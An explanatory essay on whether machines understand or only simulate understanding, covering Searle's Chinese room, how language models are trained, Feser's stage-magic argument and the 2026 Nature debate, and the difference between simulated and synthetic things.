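# Whether machines can understand or only simulate understanding, and what knowing how they are made tells us

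## What is the difference between understanding and simulating understanding?

To understand something is to grasp what it means or how it works. To simulate understanding is to reproduce its outward results, such as sensible answers to questions, whether or not one also understands. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the mid-twentieth century over whether machines could understand or only simulate understanding. Some philosophers think the answer follows from what everyone already knows about how people make computers. They argue that symbols and step-by-step procedures are tools humans invented, and that a machine running on them can no more understand a sentence than a stage magician can work real magic. Their critics reply that this argument assumes its conclusion, or that it rests on intuition and a failure of imagination. Language models, the programs behind chatbots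 such as ChatGPT, have not ended the dispute. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided on whether these models understand what they read and write.

An older and much simpler program shows where the disagreement lies. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote software that answered questions about short stories. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, described the kind of story it could handle. A man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. The story never states whether he ate the hamburger, but a human reader who is asked will presumably answer no, and so would Schank's program. If the man is instead very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, the answer changes to yes. The program could do this because it contained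 a representation of the sort of thing people know about restaurants.

Searle accepted all of that. He rejected two further claims that enthusiasts made: that the machine literally understood the story, and that the program explained how humans understand stories. He thought the computer had no understanding at all, not even the partial kind he had of German. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of research on artificial intelligence, had claimed that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as humans. The two camps could agree that every answer the program printed was right, and even agree on what it would print next, and still disagree about whether it understood. More output would do little to settle the disagreement unless they first agreed on what counts as understanding.

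### Three things "understanding" can mean

People often use "understanding" to mean a reliable ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who understand engines. They can make sense of an engine they have never seen before and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, cite the philosopher Robert Brandom for the stronger view that understanding is nothing more than practical mastery. On that view, a student of mathematics should practise the moves rather than wait for some "inner light" to go on.

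Brittleness, meaning success on familiar cases and failure on slightly altered ones, counts against understanding in this sense. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe a disputed example in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Psychologists test whether children can track someone else's false belief with stories such as one about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A person who reads the label and cannot see inside will expect chocolate. GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, could pass tests of this kind, but when Ullman made the bag in the story transparent, the model did not account for the person seeing the popcorn. Ullman took such failures as a sign that the model probably had no real grasp of other minds. Pi and colleagues later found that many of the errors went away once the story spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see, so the model may have lacked knowledge about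 bags rather than the ability to track beliefs. Although GPT-3.5 is long out of date, the example is still useful because both sides were asking what the model could reliably do, and they could settle their differences by changing the story and testing again.

Searle asked instead what he had with English sentences that he lacked with Chinese ones, and answered that he knew what the English sentences meant. Understanding in this sense is a grasp of meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* retells the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of what it would be like to lack it, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn the language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. That person could learn to match every word with its definition and still not know which one meant "horse".

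It is harder to say what a grasp of meaning consists in. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes that an agent understands a property of a subject when it has an internal model that captures the subject's regularities and lets it make adequate predictions. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and the paper argues that today's neural networks have a real but "fractured" form of it. A reader who sides with Searle will still ask what makes the internal model a model *of* anything. But the proposal does at least give researchers something to look for besides good answers.

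"Understanding" can also refer to the feeling of something falling into place. Philosophers of science mostly distrust this feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henk de Regt argued that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they are very wrong. Conversely, a mechanic on her hundredth faulty alternator may find the fault without feeling anything in particular.

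If a person can have either the feeling or the ability without the other, a machine might too. Several authors describe language models as having one part of understanding and lacking another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Yildirim and Paul, who grant the models "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, but deny them the grounded, conceptual understanding that humans have. Keller and Eisenmann describe a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues in which a machine can understand on accounts based on ability but not on accounts based on internal models. Some disputes about machine understanding are therefore partly about what the word means. Participants on either side would probably doubt that this is the whole dispute, since each side thinks its own sense of the word refers to what matters. Searle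 was impatient with arguments about the word. He granted that understanding has degrees and kinds, but insisted that there are clear cases in which a thing has none.

### Understanding and consciousness

Consciousness is separate from understanding, though the two are often debated together. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) defines consciousness by example: the sting when you pinch the back of your hand, the look of a page, a tune you hum silently. To be conscious is to have experiences of this kind. Much of what goes on in a mind is not conscious. One of his examples is the knowledge that pomegranates are red, which most people have but rarely think about. Understanding seems to be similar, since a surgeon who is fast asleep still understands anatomy in the sense that matters to her patients.

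Saying that a machine understands does not imply that it feels anything, unless "understands" refers to the experience of understanding. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding of humans. He thinks that current language models have a good deal of functional understanding within limited domains, but neither human-like understanding nor consciousness. Schwitzgebel is much less confident about what anyone can know here, at least for the AI systems of the near future. He mentions a 2024 survey in which 25% of 582 AI researchers expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100.

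Some philosophers may hold that nothing could grasp a meaning without being conscious, which would make understanding depend on consciousness, but that claim needs an argument. Several of the most important writers in this dispute, including Schwitzgebel, write about consciousness, and their arguments apply to understanding only where the reasoning is the same. An argument about whether outward signs are good evidence for an inner state might apply to both, but one that starts from what pain feels like will not apply to understanding.

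### Symbols, rules and an adding machine

The case against machine understanding depends on a few technical terms, all of which an adding machine illustrates. To add two numbers on paper, a person writes one above the other and works through the columns from right to left. In each column, she looks at the digits, writes a digit below and sometimes carries a 1 to the next column. This is an algorithm, a finite set of exact steps that someone can follow without knowing what they are for. A man who had never heard of numbers could do it too if he had a table of digit pairs. When he saw the shape "7" above the shape "5", he would look up the pair, then write the shape "2" below and a "1" at the top of the next column.

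The digits are symbols, marks that stand for something. Their syntax is their form and the rules for handling them, and their semantics is what they mean. For example, the mark "7" stands for the number seven. The man with the table uses only syntax. Searle calls symbols handled this way "formal", meaning only that one can identify them entirely by their shapes.

Unlike Searle's Chinese room, a mechanical adding machine has no person inside it. Each digit is represented by the position of a ten-position wheel, and a wheel that turns past nine moves the next wheel forward by one. The designer arranged the wheels so that their movements match arithmetic, so the sums are correct even though no wheel turns *because* of what a numeral means. People say that such a machine "knows how to" add and subtract but not divide. Searle regards this as a figure of speech, and few people disagree with him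 about adding machines. People disagree about whether a computer program, which is also a set of exact steps for handling symbols, differs from an adding machine only in size and complexity, or whether enough of the right complexity makes it different in kind.

People who think machines could understand often appeal to functionalism, the view that what makes something a particular mental state is what it does and how it connects with other things, not what it is made of. Similarly, a device made of brass wheels and one made of transistors are both adding machines because both add. For a functionalist, the belief that it is raining is the state that seeing rain tends to cause and that, together with a wish to stay dry, leads whoever has it to look for an umbrella. On this view, anything with a state connected in that way has the belief, whether it is made of neurons or silicon chips.

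Functionalists care about how a system is organised inside as well as how it behaves. Suppose that one machine adds by carrying digits and another looks up the answers in a gigantic list of sums. They give the same results, but their internal organisation differs, so a functionalist can treat them differently. Functionalists don't have to say that the machine that carries digits understands, either. Its states connect only with keys and wheels, and it never counts sheep or notices that it has received the wrong change. But functionalists do deny that being made of metal, or following rules, is enough by itself to rule out understanding.

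### How engineers build a language model

Schank's program contained knowledge about restaurants because people had put it there. A language model learns to answer questions about restaurants without anyone programming that knowledge into it.

Engineers begin with an architecture, the plan of the calculation. Keller and Eisenmann explain the Transformer, the architecture that underlies all the current models. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of values that can encode something about what the token might mean. Then a series of layers adjusts every vector based on the text before it. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment,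 and lose the animal ones if "baseball" appeared earlier. The network uses the final vectors to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

The result of the calculation depends on the network's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Before training, the weights have no useful values and the network's predictions are worthless. To improve them, engineers need a training objective, a score that measures how well the network is doing. For language models, the score is a penalty on bad predictions of the next token. If the network gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the penalty is −ln *p*. Take the sentence "The hamburger was burned, so he left without paying", and suppose that "paying" is a single token. A network that gave "paying" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.7. One that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6, and one that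 gave it 1 would incur no penalty. An automatic procedure works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the penalty, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet.

Engineers choose the architecture, the objective and the text, and training finds the weights. The objective rewards good predictions regardless of the inner steps that produce them. Researchers have to discover those steps afterwards, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that they have already found forms of internal organisation that could support understanding.

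A network at this stage can continue text but is not necessarily helpful, so engineers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on the judgements of people who compare its outputs and mark the ones they prefer. Many recent models also learn to produce intermediate reasoning before they answer. Lin stresses that the first two kinds of training alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so they are not a removable filter on top of a neutral core. The weights stay fixed after training. To write a reply, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again for the next one.

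The common description of a language model as a next-word predictor is accurate about this last loop. It is less informative than it sounds, because after the further training the probabilities no longer track what would most likely come next on the internet. In the old dispute, a follower of Searle can point out that at the lowest level the computer handles token 359 by its form, much as the adding machine handles a wheel position. But no programmer wrote the rules that connect burned hamburgers with unpaid bills, so the makers cannot find out what the model does with the story just by reading their own instructions.

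### What would make it true, and how could anyone tell?

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, hoped to avoid arguments about the word "think". He thought it absurd to define the word by common usage, because an opinion poll could then settle whether machines can think. He proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. People now call this the Turing test, though they usually mean a simpler version in which a judge has to tell a machine from a human.

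Readers have taken the game as an answer to two separate questions: what would make it true that a machine understands, and how anyone could tell. Measles illustrates the difference. A child has measles if they are infected with a certain virus, but a doctor usually goes by the rash. A child can have a rash without having measles, or carry the virus for days before any rash appears.

If understanding is a reliable ability, performance is both the understanding itself and the evidence for it, though any test samples only a few performances. If understanding is instead a grasp of meaning, or a way in which a mind organises what it knows, good answers are only evidence, and their weight depends on what else could have produced them. Queloz and Beckmann take this second view, arguing that competence is a matter of behaviour, while understanding is a matter of how a mind is organised. People care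 about understanding largely because it is a guide to competence. A patient, for example, sees only a small part of a doctor's work, mostly on routine cases, and so looks for signs of understanding, such as a good explanation, before trusting her with a hard case.

Researchers seem to separate the question of whether a model can understand language from the question of whether a test could show it. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) polled specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and let them use whatever definition of "understand" they preferred. 51% agreed that a model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) quotes this wording. Only 43% of the men and 21% of the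 women thought that text-only tests could measure such understanding. The poll is four years old and predates ChatGPT, so it is no guide to what the field thinks now. But some respondents must have believed, without contradiction, that a model could understand language and that no typed exchange would establish it.

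## What is the illusionist argument, and does it assume its conclusion?

The philosopher Edward Feser thinks we already know that computers understand nothing, because we know how they work, and that their performance is therefore irrelevant. This goes further than doubting that a typed exchange could ever reveal understanding, which leaves open whether machines understand. His argument is "illusionist" because it compares computers with stage illusionists, and it is unrelated to illusionism, a theory of consciousness. Feser usually writes about "intelligence" rather than "understanding", but his denial covers any grasp of what their symbols mean.

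### The comparison with stage magic

Feser set out the comparison in a 2019 blog post, *Artificial intelligence and magical thinking*, much of which is quoted in Mind Matters' *Computers Are No Smarter Than Tinkertoys*. He starts from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's saying that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." According to The New Atlantis' *When Technology Ceases to Amaze*, Clarke thought that someone like Leonardo da Vinci or Archimedes could have understood a helicopter, but that a computer or a nuclear reactor would have baffled the most learned engineers of the past.

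Feser points out that people can read the saying in two ways. It could mean that advanced technology can fool people into thinking it is magic, which is plausible, or that it really is magic, which is silly, since a television does not become magical just because a viewer cannot explain it. He thinks that people who believe a sufficiently advanced program really is intelligent make the same mistake as the second reading.

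Feser's main example is the magicians Penn and Teller. Someone impressed by their act might wonder whether it is real magic. A better trick would give him no more reason to think so, because the performers would still be using sleight of hand and other ordinary means. Feser says that building a computer is likewise "a clever exercise in simulation, nothing more", and that it makes no difference how convincing the simulation is, because we know the methods.

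Feser explains the methods by describing what happens inside a computer. Its basic parts are logic gates. One common kind produces a high voltage only when both of its inputs have a high voltage, just as a sentence of the form "A and B" is true only when A and B are both true. If engineers let a high voltage stand for "true", they can therefore use the gate to find out whether "A and B" is true. A patient person could build similar gates from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set of rods and spools. Feser thinks that, apart from its designers' intentions, a Tinkertoy computer is only a lot of sticks moving around, "as stupidly as if they had been tossed down the stairs". He sees no more meaning in the currents of an electronic computer than in those of a toaster. In his view, all the intelligence is in the designers and users, and neither computer does any logic by itself, just as scratch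 paper does no logic when someone writes logical symbols on it.

The Tinkertoy example is good because it takes away the glamour of electronics. Anyone who thinks a silicon computer could understand English because of the program it runs should say the same of an enormous Tinkertoy computer running the same program. Many functionalists would, but Feser expects his readers to find this absurd.

Mind Matters' *If Computers Are Intelligent, Climbing a Tree Is Flying* quotes Feser's review of Gary Smith's book *The AI Delusion*, in which he makes a similar point about slide rules. A slide rule is a ruler with a sliding strip, both marked with numbers spaced according to their logarithms. To multiply 2 by 3, the user lines up the strip's 1 with the ruler's 2 and reads the number on the ruler opposite the strip's 3. That number is 6, because the user has added lengths representing log 2 and log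 3, and log 2 + log 3 = log 6. Feser says that the user does the calculating and that the slide rule comprehends none of the numbers on its surface.

Smith's example is a program that looks for the word "betrayal" in texts. It will miss stories about betrayal that never use the word and pick out texts that use the word but are about something else. The program often gets the right result because the word and the concept tend to appear together. Smith thinks calling this intelligence would be like calling tree-climbing flying.

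Today's language models are far better than that program, and can usually recognise a betrayal in a story that never names it. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that such improvements make no difference to whether a machine understands. He says, in Searle's terms, that all algorithms, including those of machine learning, respond to the syntax of symbols and not to their semantics. The letters "love" usually express the concept of love, so a program that follows the letters closely enough can write much as a person would. When the letters do not match the concept, the program may make a mistake that shows it did not understand. More data may remove such mistakes, but Feser thinks this only makes the simulation more convincing, as when the magicians Penn and Teller improve their act.

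### The argument in three premises

Feser does not number his premises, but the argument seems to be this:

1. People build computers to produce intelligent-looking output by means that need no intelligence in the machine.
2. Methods of a type that can yield only imitation yield only imitation, however good the imitation is.
3. The methods of computing are of that type.

So computers only imitate intelligence.

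Premise 2 is close to a truism, and it explains why Feser thinks it doesn't matter how convincing a computer's answers are. If computing can produce only imitation, then even a brilliant answer from a computer is an imitation. But someone who isn't sure whether that is true has no reason yet to ignore the brilliant answers. Feser's dismissal of them depends on premise 3, so it can't also be a reason to accept premise 3.

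Premise 1 is ambiguous. It may mean that each step of a computation needs no intelligence. That is true of any algorithm, and functionalists agree, but premise 3 does not follow from it. No step in turning flour, water and yeast into bread requires bread, yet the result is bread. Premise 1 may instead mean that the whole process, however large, involves no intelligence. In that case, Feser is assuming what he set out to prove. Either way, he needs another reason to believe premise 3.

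### The exchange over the article in *Nature*

Feser wrote his 2026 post in reply to a short commentary in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, they started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They required breadth, or abilities across areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance in each. They gave no exact threshold because they thought people could recognise clear cases without one, such as that humans have general intelligence and that a pocket calculator lacks it despite being better at sums than any human.

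Their case for language models resembles the way people judge one another. People judge whether someone understands by her behaviour, her conversation and the problems she can solve, without looking inside her head. No single test is decisive, but the evidence builds up. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the authors' three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next is expert achievement, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discovery. The authors thought that the best models had already reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to insist on the third, which few humans reach. Johnson also mentions a March 2025 test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for humans.

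Feser reads all this as an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept whichever hypothesis would best explain the evidence, as when we infer from a street wet from end to end that it has probably rained. On this reading, "the model is intelligent" and "the model only simulates intelligence" are rival hypotheses about the same performances. Feser thinks this gets the sceptic's position wrong. To say that Penn and Teller only simulate magic is to make "a simple and straightforward conceptual point" about their methods, not to choose the hypothesis that best fits the data, and he thinks the same is true of computers.

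Feser's point is partly conceptual, since a performance that uses only sleight of hand is not magic. But the claim that Penn and Teller use only sleight of hand is factual, and most people in the audience have not seen how the tricks work. They believe it because the performers present themselves as entertainers, other entertainers do similar things, and there is no good evidence that anyone has magical powers. This is an inference to the best explanation, but it is so safe that people don't usually spell it out.

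Similarly, even if no process that responds only to the form of symbols could understand anything, that would not settle whether everything that goes on in a trained network is such a process. Leon Bergen, the linguist among the *Nature* authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. Feser could answer that Bergen is missing only the details, like a spectator who cannot explain a card trick but knows that it is a trick. But that answer assumes premise 3, that no arrangement of computing methods, however elaborate, could produce understanding.

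The philosopher Tim Maudlin defended a position between the two in a comment on Daily Nous. He agrees with the *Nature* article that people infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, but he thinks the inference must take account of how the behaviour came about. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if she learned that many people had been working hard to make imitation fruit. Likewise, Maudlin thinks that good answers from a human are strong evidence of intelligence, but that the same answers from a machine built by a large team of engineers are not. For him, knowing how a machine was made changes the weight of the evidence, whereas for Feser it settles the matter. The shopper could still cut the apple open to check, and Maudlin's approach seems to leave room for examining the inside of a machine in a similar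 way.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also reject the conclusion of the *Nature* article, but mostly on empirical grounds. They stress that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had never seen the pictures before, but this is little evidence that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. In a more recent comparison, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges. But where the evidence was thin or mixed, the humans tended to hold back and mention their uncertainty, while the models tended to give a confident verdict. A later model might do better on such a comparison, which would weaken this part of their case, whereas Feser's argument does not depend on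 how models perform.

### Does the *Nature* article beg the question?

An argument begs the question when it relies on a premise that no one would have reason to accept without already accepting the conclusion. Feser accuses Chen and colleagues of this, and most of his case concerns their definition.

He complains that it is circular to define intelligence by "cognitive tasks" if those are just the tasks that require intelligence. This is not very persuasive, because the authors give examples. One can pick out proving theorems, translating poems and planning a journey as the relevant tasks without a theory of intelligence. It is still unclear what counts as doing them. If translating a poem only means producing a good translation, the definition is not circular, but a system that only mimics understanding could satisfy it. If it means producing one *by understanding the poem*, then whether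 language models can do the task is exactly what is in dispute.

Feser's more serious complaint is that the definition is too broad to separate intelligence from mimicry. He imagines a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and announces that the evidence is clear and he has found gold. Even if the miner is right, he has not shown it, because pyrite, or fool's gold, might also fit that definition. Maudlin supports this complaint with an example that assumes nothing controversial about computers. In principle, a gigantic table could list a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that only looked up its replies in the table would pass any typed test, and Maudlin thinks nobody would call it intelligent. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, but it only needs to be conceivable to show that intelligence does not consist in producing good output.

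Maudlin then says that language models prove an unintelligent system with good output can be much smaller than the universe. Here he begs the question himself, since the *Nature* authors deny that language models are unintelligent.

The miner's story also helps Feser's opponents more than he allows. People told gold from pyrite long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. They started with samples that everyone agreed were gold and found that gold was denser than pyrite and soft enough to dent. They could do this without knowing what gold was, because they had tests that pyrite would fail. Chen and colleagues propose a similar method, starting from humans as clear cases. They still need to give their critics a reason to think that a mimic would fail their tests.

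Feser also objects that abilities in mathematics and language are not the essence of intelligence, even if they always follow from it. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of what it is, but its essence has to do with being H₂O, and heavy water is clear and liquid too. This is a fair point about definitions, but it is less damaging to an argument from evidence. A rash can be good evidence of measles without being the essence of the disease.

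Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He says that a good definition should be an independent guide to who is right about machines, but it is doubtful that his is one. A believer in machine intelligence will say that language models form concepts, and Feser will say that they only simulate having them. To settle this, they would first have to agree on what having a concept means. Feser also notes that injury or immaturity can block a person's ability to do mathematics, and takes this as a sign that the ability is not the essence of intelligence. One reader of his post objected that injury and immaturity can block abstract thought and logical reasoning too.

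The charge of assuming the conclusion is fair against the *Nature* article in two places. The article says that intelligence is "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates", which assumes functionalism about intelligence, a view Feser and Searle both reject. It also says that having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. As Ali Hasan remarked on Daily Nous, this conflicts with Searle's view, and the article does not address the conflict. A follower of Searle will say that a system could correctly answer every question about what would happen without understanding the answers. So the article begs the question if it is meant to prove that language models are intelligent from a definition in terms of performance, but not if it is meant to claim that performance is good evidence of intelligence. Someone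 undecided about functionalism can accept that claim and still argue about how good the evidence is.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, makes a different charge of circularity. He describes a language model as a system that engineers designed to deceive functionalists, and says it is circular to use the same tests to build and evaluate a system. Reusing the tests is a reason for caution about the evidence, but it is not circular reasoning in itself. A student who has practised on old exam papers may know the subject or may only have learned the format, and an examiner can check by setting a new kind of question.

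### Does Feser beg the question?

Feser's argument is open to the same charge, and whether the charge holds depends on what supports premise 3. The corresponding premise about stage magic is easy to support, because we know that real magic would require some power beyond the ordinary workings of nature. A wizard who makes a coin vanish and a conjuror who hides it up his sleeve both end up with an empty hand, and only the means they used makes one magic and the other a trick. Once we know that the conjuror used his sleeve, we know that it wasn't magic, without first having to settle any disputed question about the nature of magic.

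An obvious objection is that it is always safe to call a magical performance fake because magic is not real, whereas understanding is real and at least some creatures have it. Feser replies that this is irrelevant, because even if magic were real, Penn and Teller would not be doing it. He is right about that, just as people can know that a horse with a horn glued to its head is not a unicorn even though unicorns do not exist. But they know this because the idea of a unicorn specifies that the horn grows there. Likewise, the idea of magic rules out tricks with sleeves and trapdoors, but the idea of understanding does not obviously rule out any particular mechanism. If neuroscientists discovered exactly how a surgeon's brain stores what she knows about anatomy, her patients would not conclude that she had never understood it.

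There is also no agreed account of what understanding or intelligence requires for Feser to appeal to. When Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) put the *Nature* article to readers of a philosophy blog, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini replied that the article's conclusion had been true for more than two years, and the next person replied "No, of course not." Another reader thought that "human intelligence" had no single coherent definition, much as Wittgenstein argued about the word "game". *Turing cycles* (2026), a post on another philosophy blog, calls human-level intelligence a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the article's question may be yes in one sense and no in another. People can disagree about the nature of something and still recognise clear cases of it, and Feser can fairly say that a slide rule clearly understands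 nothing. But language models are not a clear case, and his opponents dispute that they resemble slide rules.

Some readers of Feser's post pressed him on the comparison with brains, and one posted an objection that the language model Claude had written at the reader's request: a single neuron also responds only to physical signals, without any grasp of the thought to which it contributes. If a process that responds only to physical properties can yield only imitation, then it seems that brains can yield only imitation too. The objection is reasonable, and a reader who defended Feser accepted its central point. He said that no purely material system works with meaning as such, and that this is the whole reason followers of Aquinas believe in an immaterial intellect.

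If that is right, the comparison with magic fits very well. Human understanding, like magic, would require something that physical processes cannot provide, so knowing that a computer is purely physical would be enough to show that it cannot understand. But the argument would then depend on a controversial theory of the human mind. Feser defends that theory at length in his book *Immortal Souls*, so he is not simply assuming it, but his conclusion is not the simple point about computers that he takes it to be. Searle thought that brains are physical and do understand, so he needed a different reason to deny that programs could. He had to say that brains have some power that running a program does not provide.

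Feser is also inconsistent about performance. He says that slips reveal a program's lack of understanding, but that removing them would show nothing. By probability theory, if seeing a slip should lower someone's confidence that a program understands, then looking for one and not finding it should raise that confidence, if only slightly. He could drop the remark about slips and argue only from the methods, as some of his defenders do. When a reader asked whether there was any behaviour that computers would never manage for lack of intelligence, another replied that the question about behaviour "has nothing to do with it". That position is consistent, but it makes the whole argument depend on premise 3.

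The comparison with Penn and Teller gives premise 3 no support of its own. It illustrates what would follow if computing were a method of the wrong type, and a person who doubts that it is will also doubt that computers resemble Penn and Teller in the relevant way. Taken by itself, then, the comparison begs the question. The longer argument need not, because Feser also makes claims about symbols, rules and designers that someone could accept or reject without having made up their mind about machine understanding. There are at least five grounds on which premise 3 could rest:

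- Symbols in a computer have only borrowed meaning. The marks on a slide rule stand for numbers because people use them that way, and perhaps the same is true of everything inside a computer. Feser relies on this in the Tinkertoy passage, and elsewhere he draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke to argue against the idea that the mind is a computer.
- A computer's rules respond only to the form of symbols. Even if the symbols did have meanings, the machine would still handle them by their voltages. The best-known defence of this idea is Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for characters he cannot read.
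- The intelligence in a made thing is its maker's. A good chess program would then show how clever its programmers were, as a good map shows the skill of the surveyor.
- The known mechanism explains everything the machine does. If the weights and the arithmetic fully account for each word of an answer, there may seem to be nothing left for understanding to explain.
- The purpose of the machine is imitation. This is probably too weak to support premise 3 by itself, since an actor who plays a doctor on television may also have a medical degree. But viewers would be unwise to take his bedside manner as evidence of it.

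## When is a simulation of something the thing itself?

Feser calls building a computer an exercise in simulation, and that word may seem to settle whether the machine understands. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a lecture for BBC radio, Searle (1984) held that "no simulation by itself ever constitutes duplication". He noted that people can use a computer to simulate the flow of money in the British economy, rainstorms around London or warehouse fires in the east of the city. Nobody expects the simulated storm to leave them wet or the simulated fire to burn their house down, so Searle asked why anyone in their right mind would expect a simulation of mental processes to have mental processes.

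Searle is right that a simulated storm or fire isn't a real one, but some other simulations do seem to be the thing itself. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *Philosophical Foundations* (2003) notes that most people are comfortable saying that a computer simulation of addition is addition, and that one of a chess game is a chess game. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, imagine software that imitates a desktop calculator down to its logic gates. When someone types in 2 + 2 and gets 4, the software has added the numbers just as much as the calculator would have, even though it has no plastic buttons. Likewise, someone who loses to a chess program has lost a game of chess, even if there were no wooden pieces. Searle could reply that a calculator adds only in the sense that its users interpret what it does as addition. Unless he is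 right about that, a simulation is sometimes the thing itself.

### Where to look for a simulated storm

Even the claim that a simulated storm is not a storm can be disputed. In *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (Hofstadter, 1981), a dialogue that also appears in the anthology *The Mind's I*, three students argue about a simulated hurricane. Chris, a physics student, thinks it is obviously not a hurricane, because no 200-mile-an-hour winds tear up the computer's memory and no rainwater floods the machine room. Sandy, a philosophy student, replies that Chris is looking in the wrong place. A detailed enough program could include simulated people, and to them the wind and rain would be real. Anyone outside the simulation would need "computational glasses", a way of decoding the computer's memory, to see the damage.

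Chris objects that with glasses like these one could call anything a hurricane. Sandy has compared decoding the memory to decoding Morse code on a radio, which can reveal a person at the other end. Pat, a biology student, has a better objection than Chris's: with the radio there really is a person somewhere, but there is nothing behind the simulated hurricane, which is like a shadow without an object to cast it. Sandy eventually admits that calling a simulated hurricane a hurricane is "pretty silly", though she is later tempted to do so again when the simulation includes every atom.

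Sandy's simulated people support her argument only if they can feel wet, and the students disagree about whether a simulated person can feel or think anything. But she is right that Searle's example depends on where the observer stands. He asks whether anyone *outside* the computer gets wet, which is a sensible question about a storm because people mostly want to know how storms will affect them. Simulated rain never leaves the computer, but people outside can use the answer to a simulated sum like any other answer. A program's answer to a question about a burned hamburger is also a real answer that people can use, though this doesn't show that the program understood the question.

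### Simulated and synthetic diamonds

In 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland distinguished simulated diamonds from synthetic ones. Cubic zirconia is a simulated diamond. It sparkles much like a diamond but contains no carbon. A synthetic diamond is carbon with the crystal structure of a diamond, so it *is* a diamond, even though it grew in a laboratory. An untrained person might be unable to tell either of them from a mined diamond.

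People use "artificial" both for real instances of a thing and for imitations of it. *Artificial Intelligence Simulation, Not Synthesis*, an article in *Skeptic* magazine, gives the examples of artificial light, which is light, and artificial grass, which is not grass. It argues that the founders of artificial intelligence set out in 1956 to synthesise intelligence but that the field has mostly simulated it since. The article predates ChatGPT, and a reader could accept the distinction but disagree about whether today's systems simulate intelligence or synthesise it.

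Russell and Norvig give more examples. When the chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea in a laboratory in the nineteenth century, chemists agreed it was urea because it had the right physical properties. Artificial sweeteners also count as sweeteners, though artificial flowers don't count as flowers. Sometimes a thing's origin is what matters. The philosopher Daniel Dennett noted that a chemically perfect copy of Château Latour, a wine from one particular estate, would still not be Château Latour. A perfect copy of a Picasso is not a Picasso either.

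Russell and Norvig conclude that convention seems to determine whether a thing's behaviour or its origin counts, and that no convention exists yet for artificial minds. This is plausible for a word like "swim". They mention that English speakers don't say that ships swim, although the equivalent Russian verb does apply to ships. Speakers of the two languages can differ on this without disagreeing about what ships do. Convention is a less plausible answer for urea. Chemists could have reserved the name for the substance that animals make, but they would still have found that the laboratory product behaved in the same way. If understanding is more like urea than like swimming, there would still be something to discover about machines after we agreed on how to use the word.

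### Organisation or material

Chandaria and colleagues explain the difference between the hurricane and the calculator using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing systems that process information. The highest level is what the system does, such as sorting a list of names. The middle level is the procedure it follows, and there are several ways to sort a list. The lowest level is the physical thing that carries out the procedure, which could be a laptop or a person with a box of index cards. A computer simulation keeps the pattern of the thing it simulates but leaves out the original material.

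This suggests that a simulation has a property if that property depends only on organisation or function, but lacks it if the property depends on the material or its physical effects. Chandaria and colleagues mention that digital currency is real currency, whereas a tikka masala simulated on a computer is not a real tikka masala.

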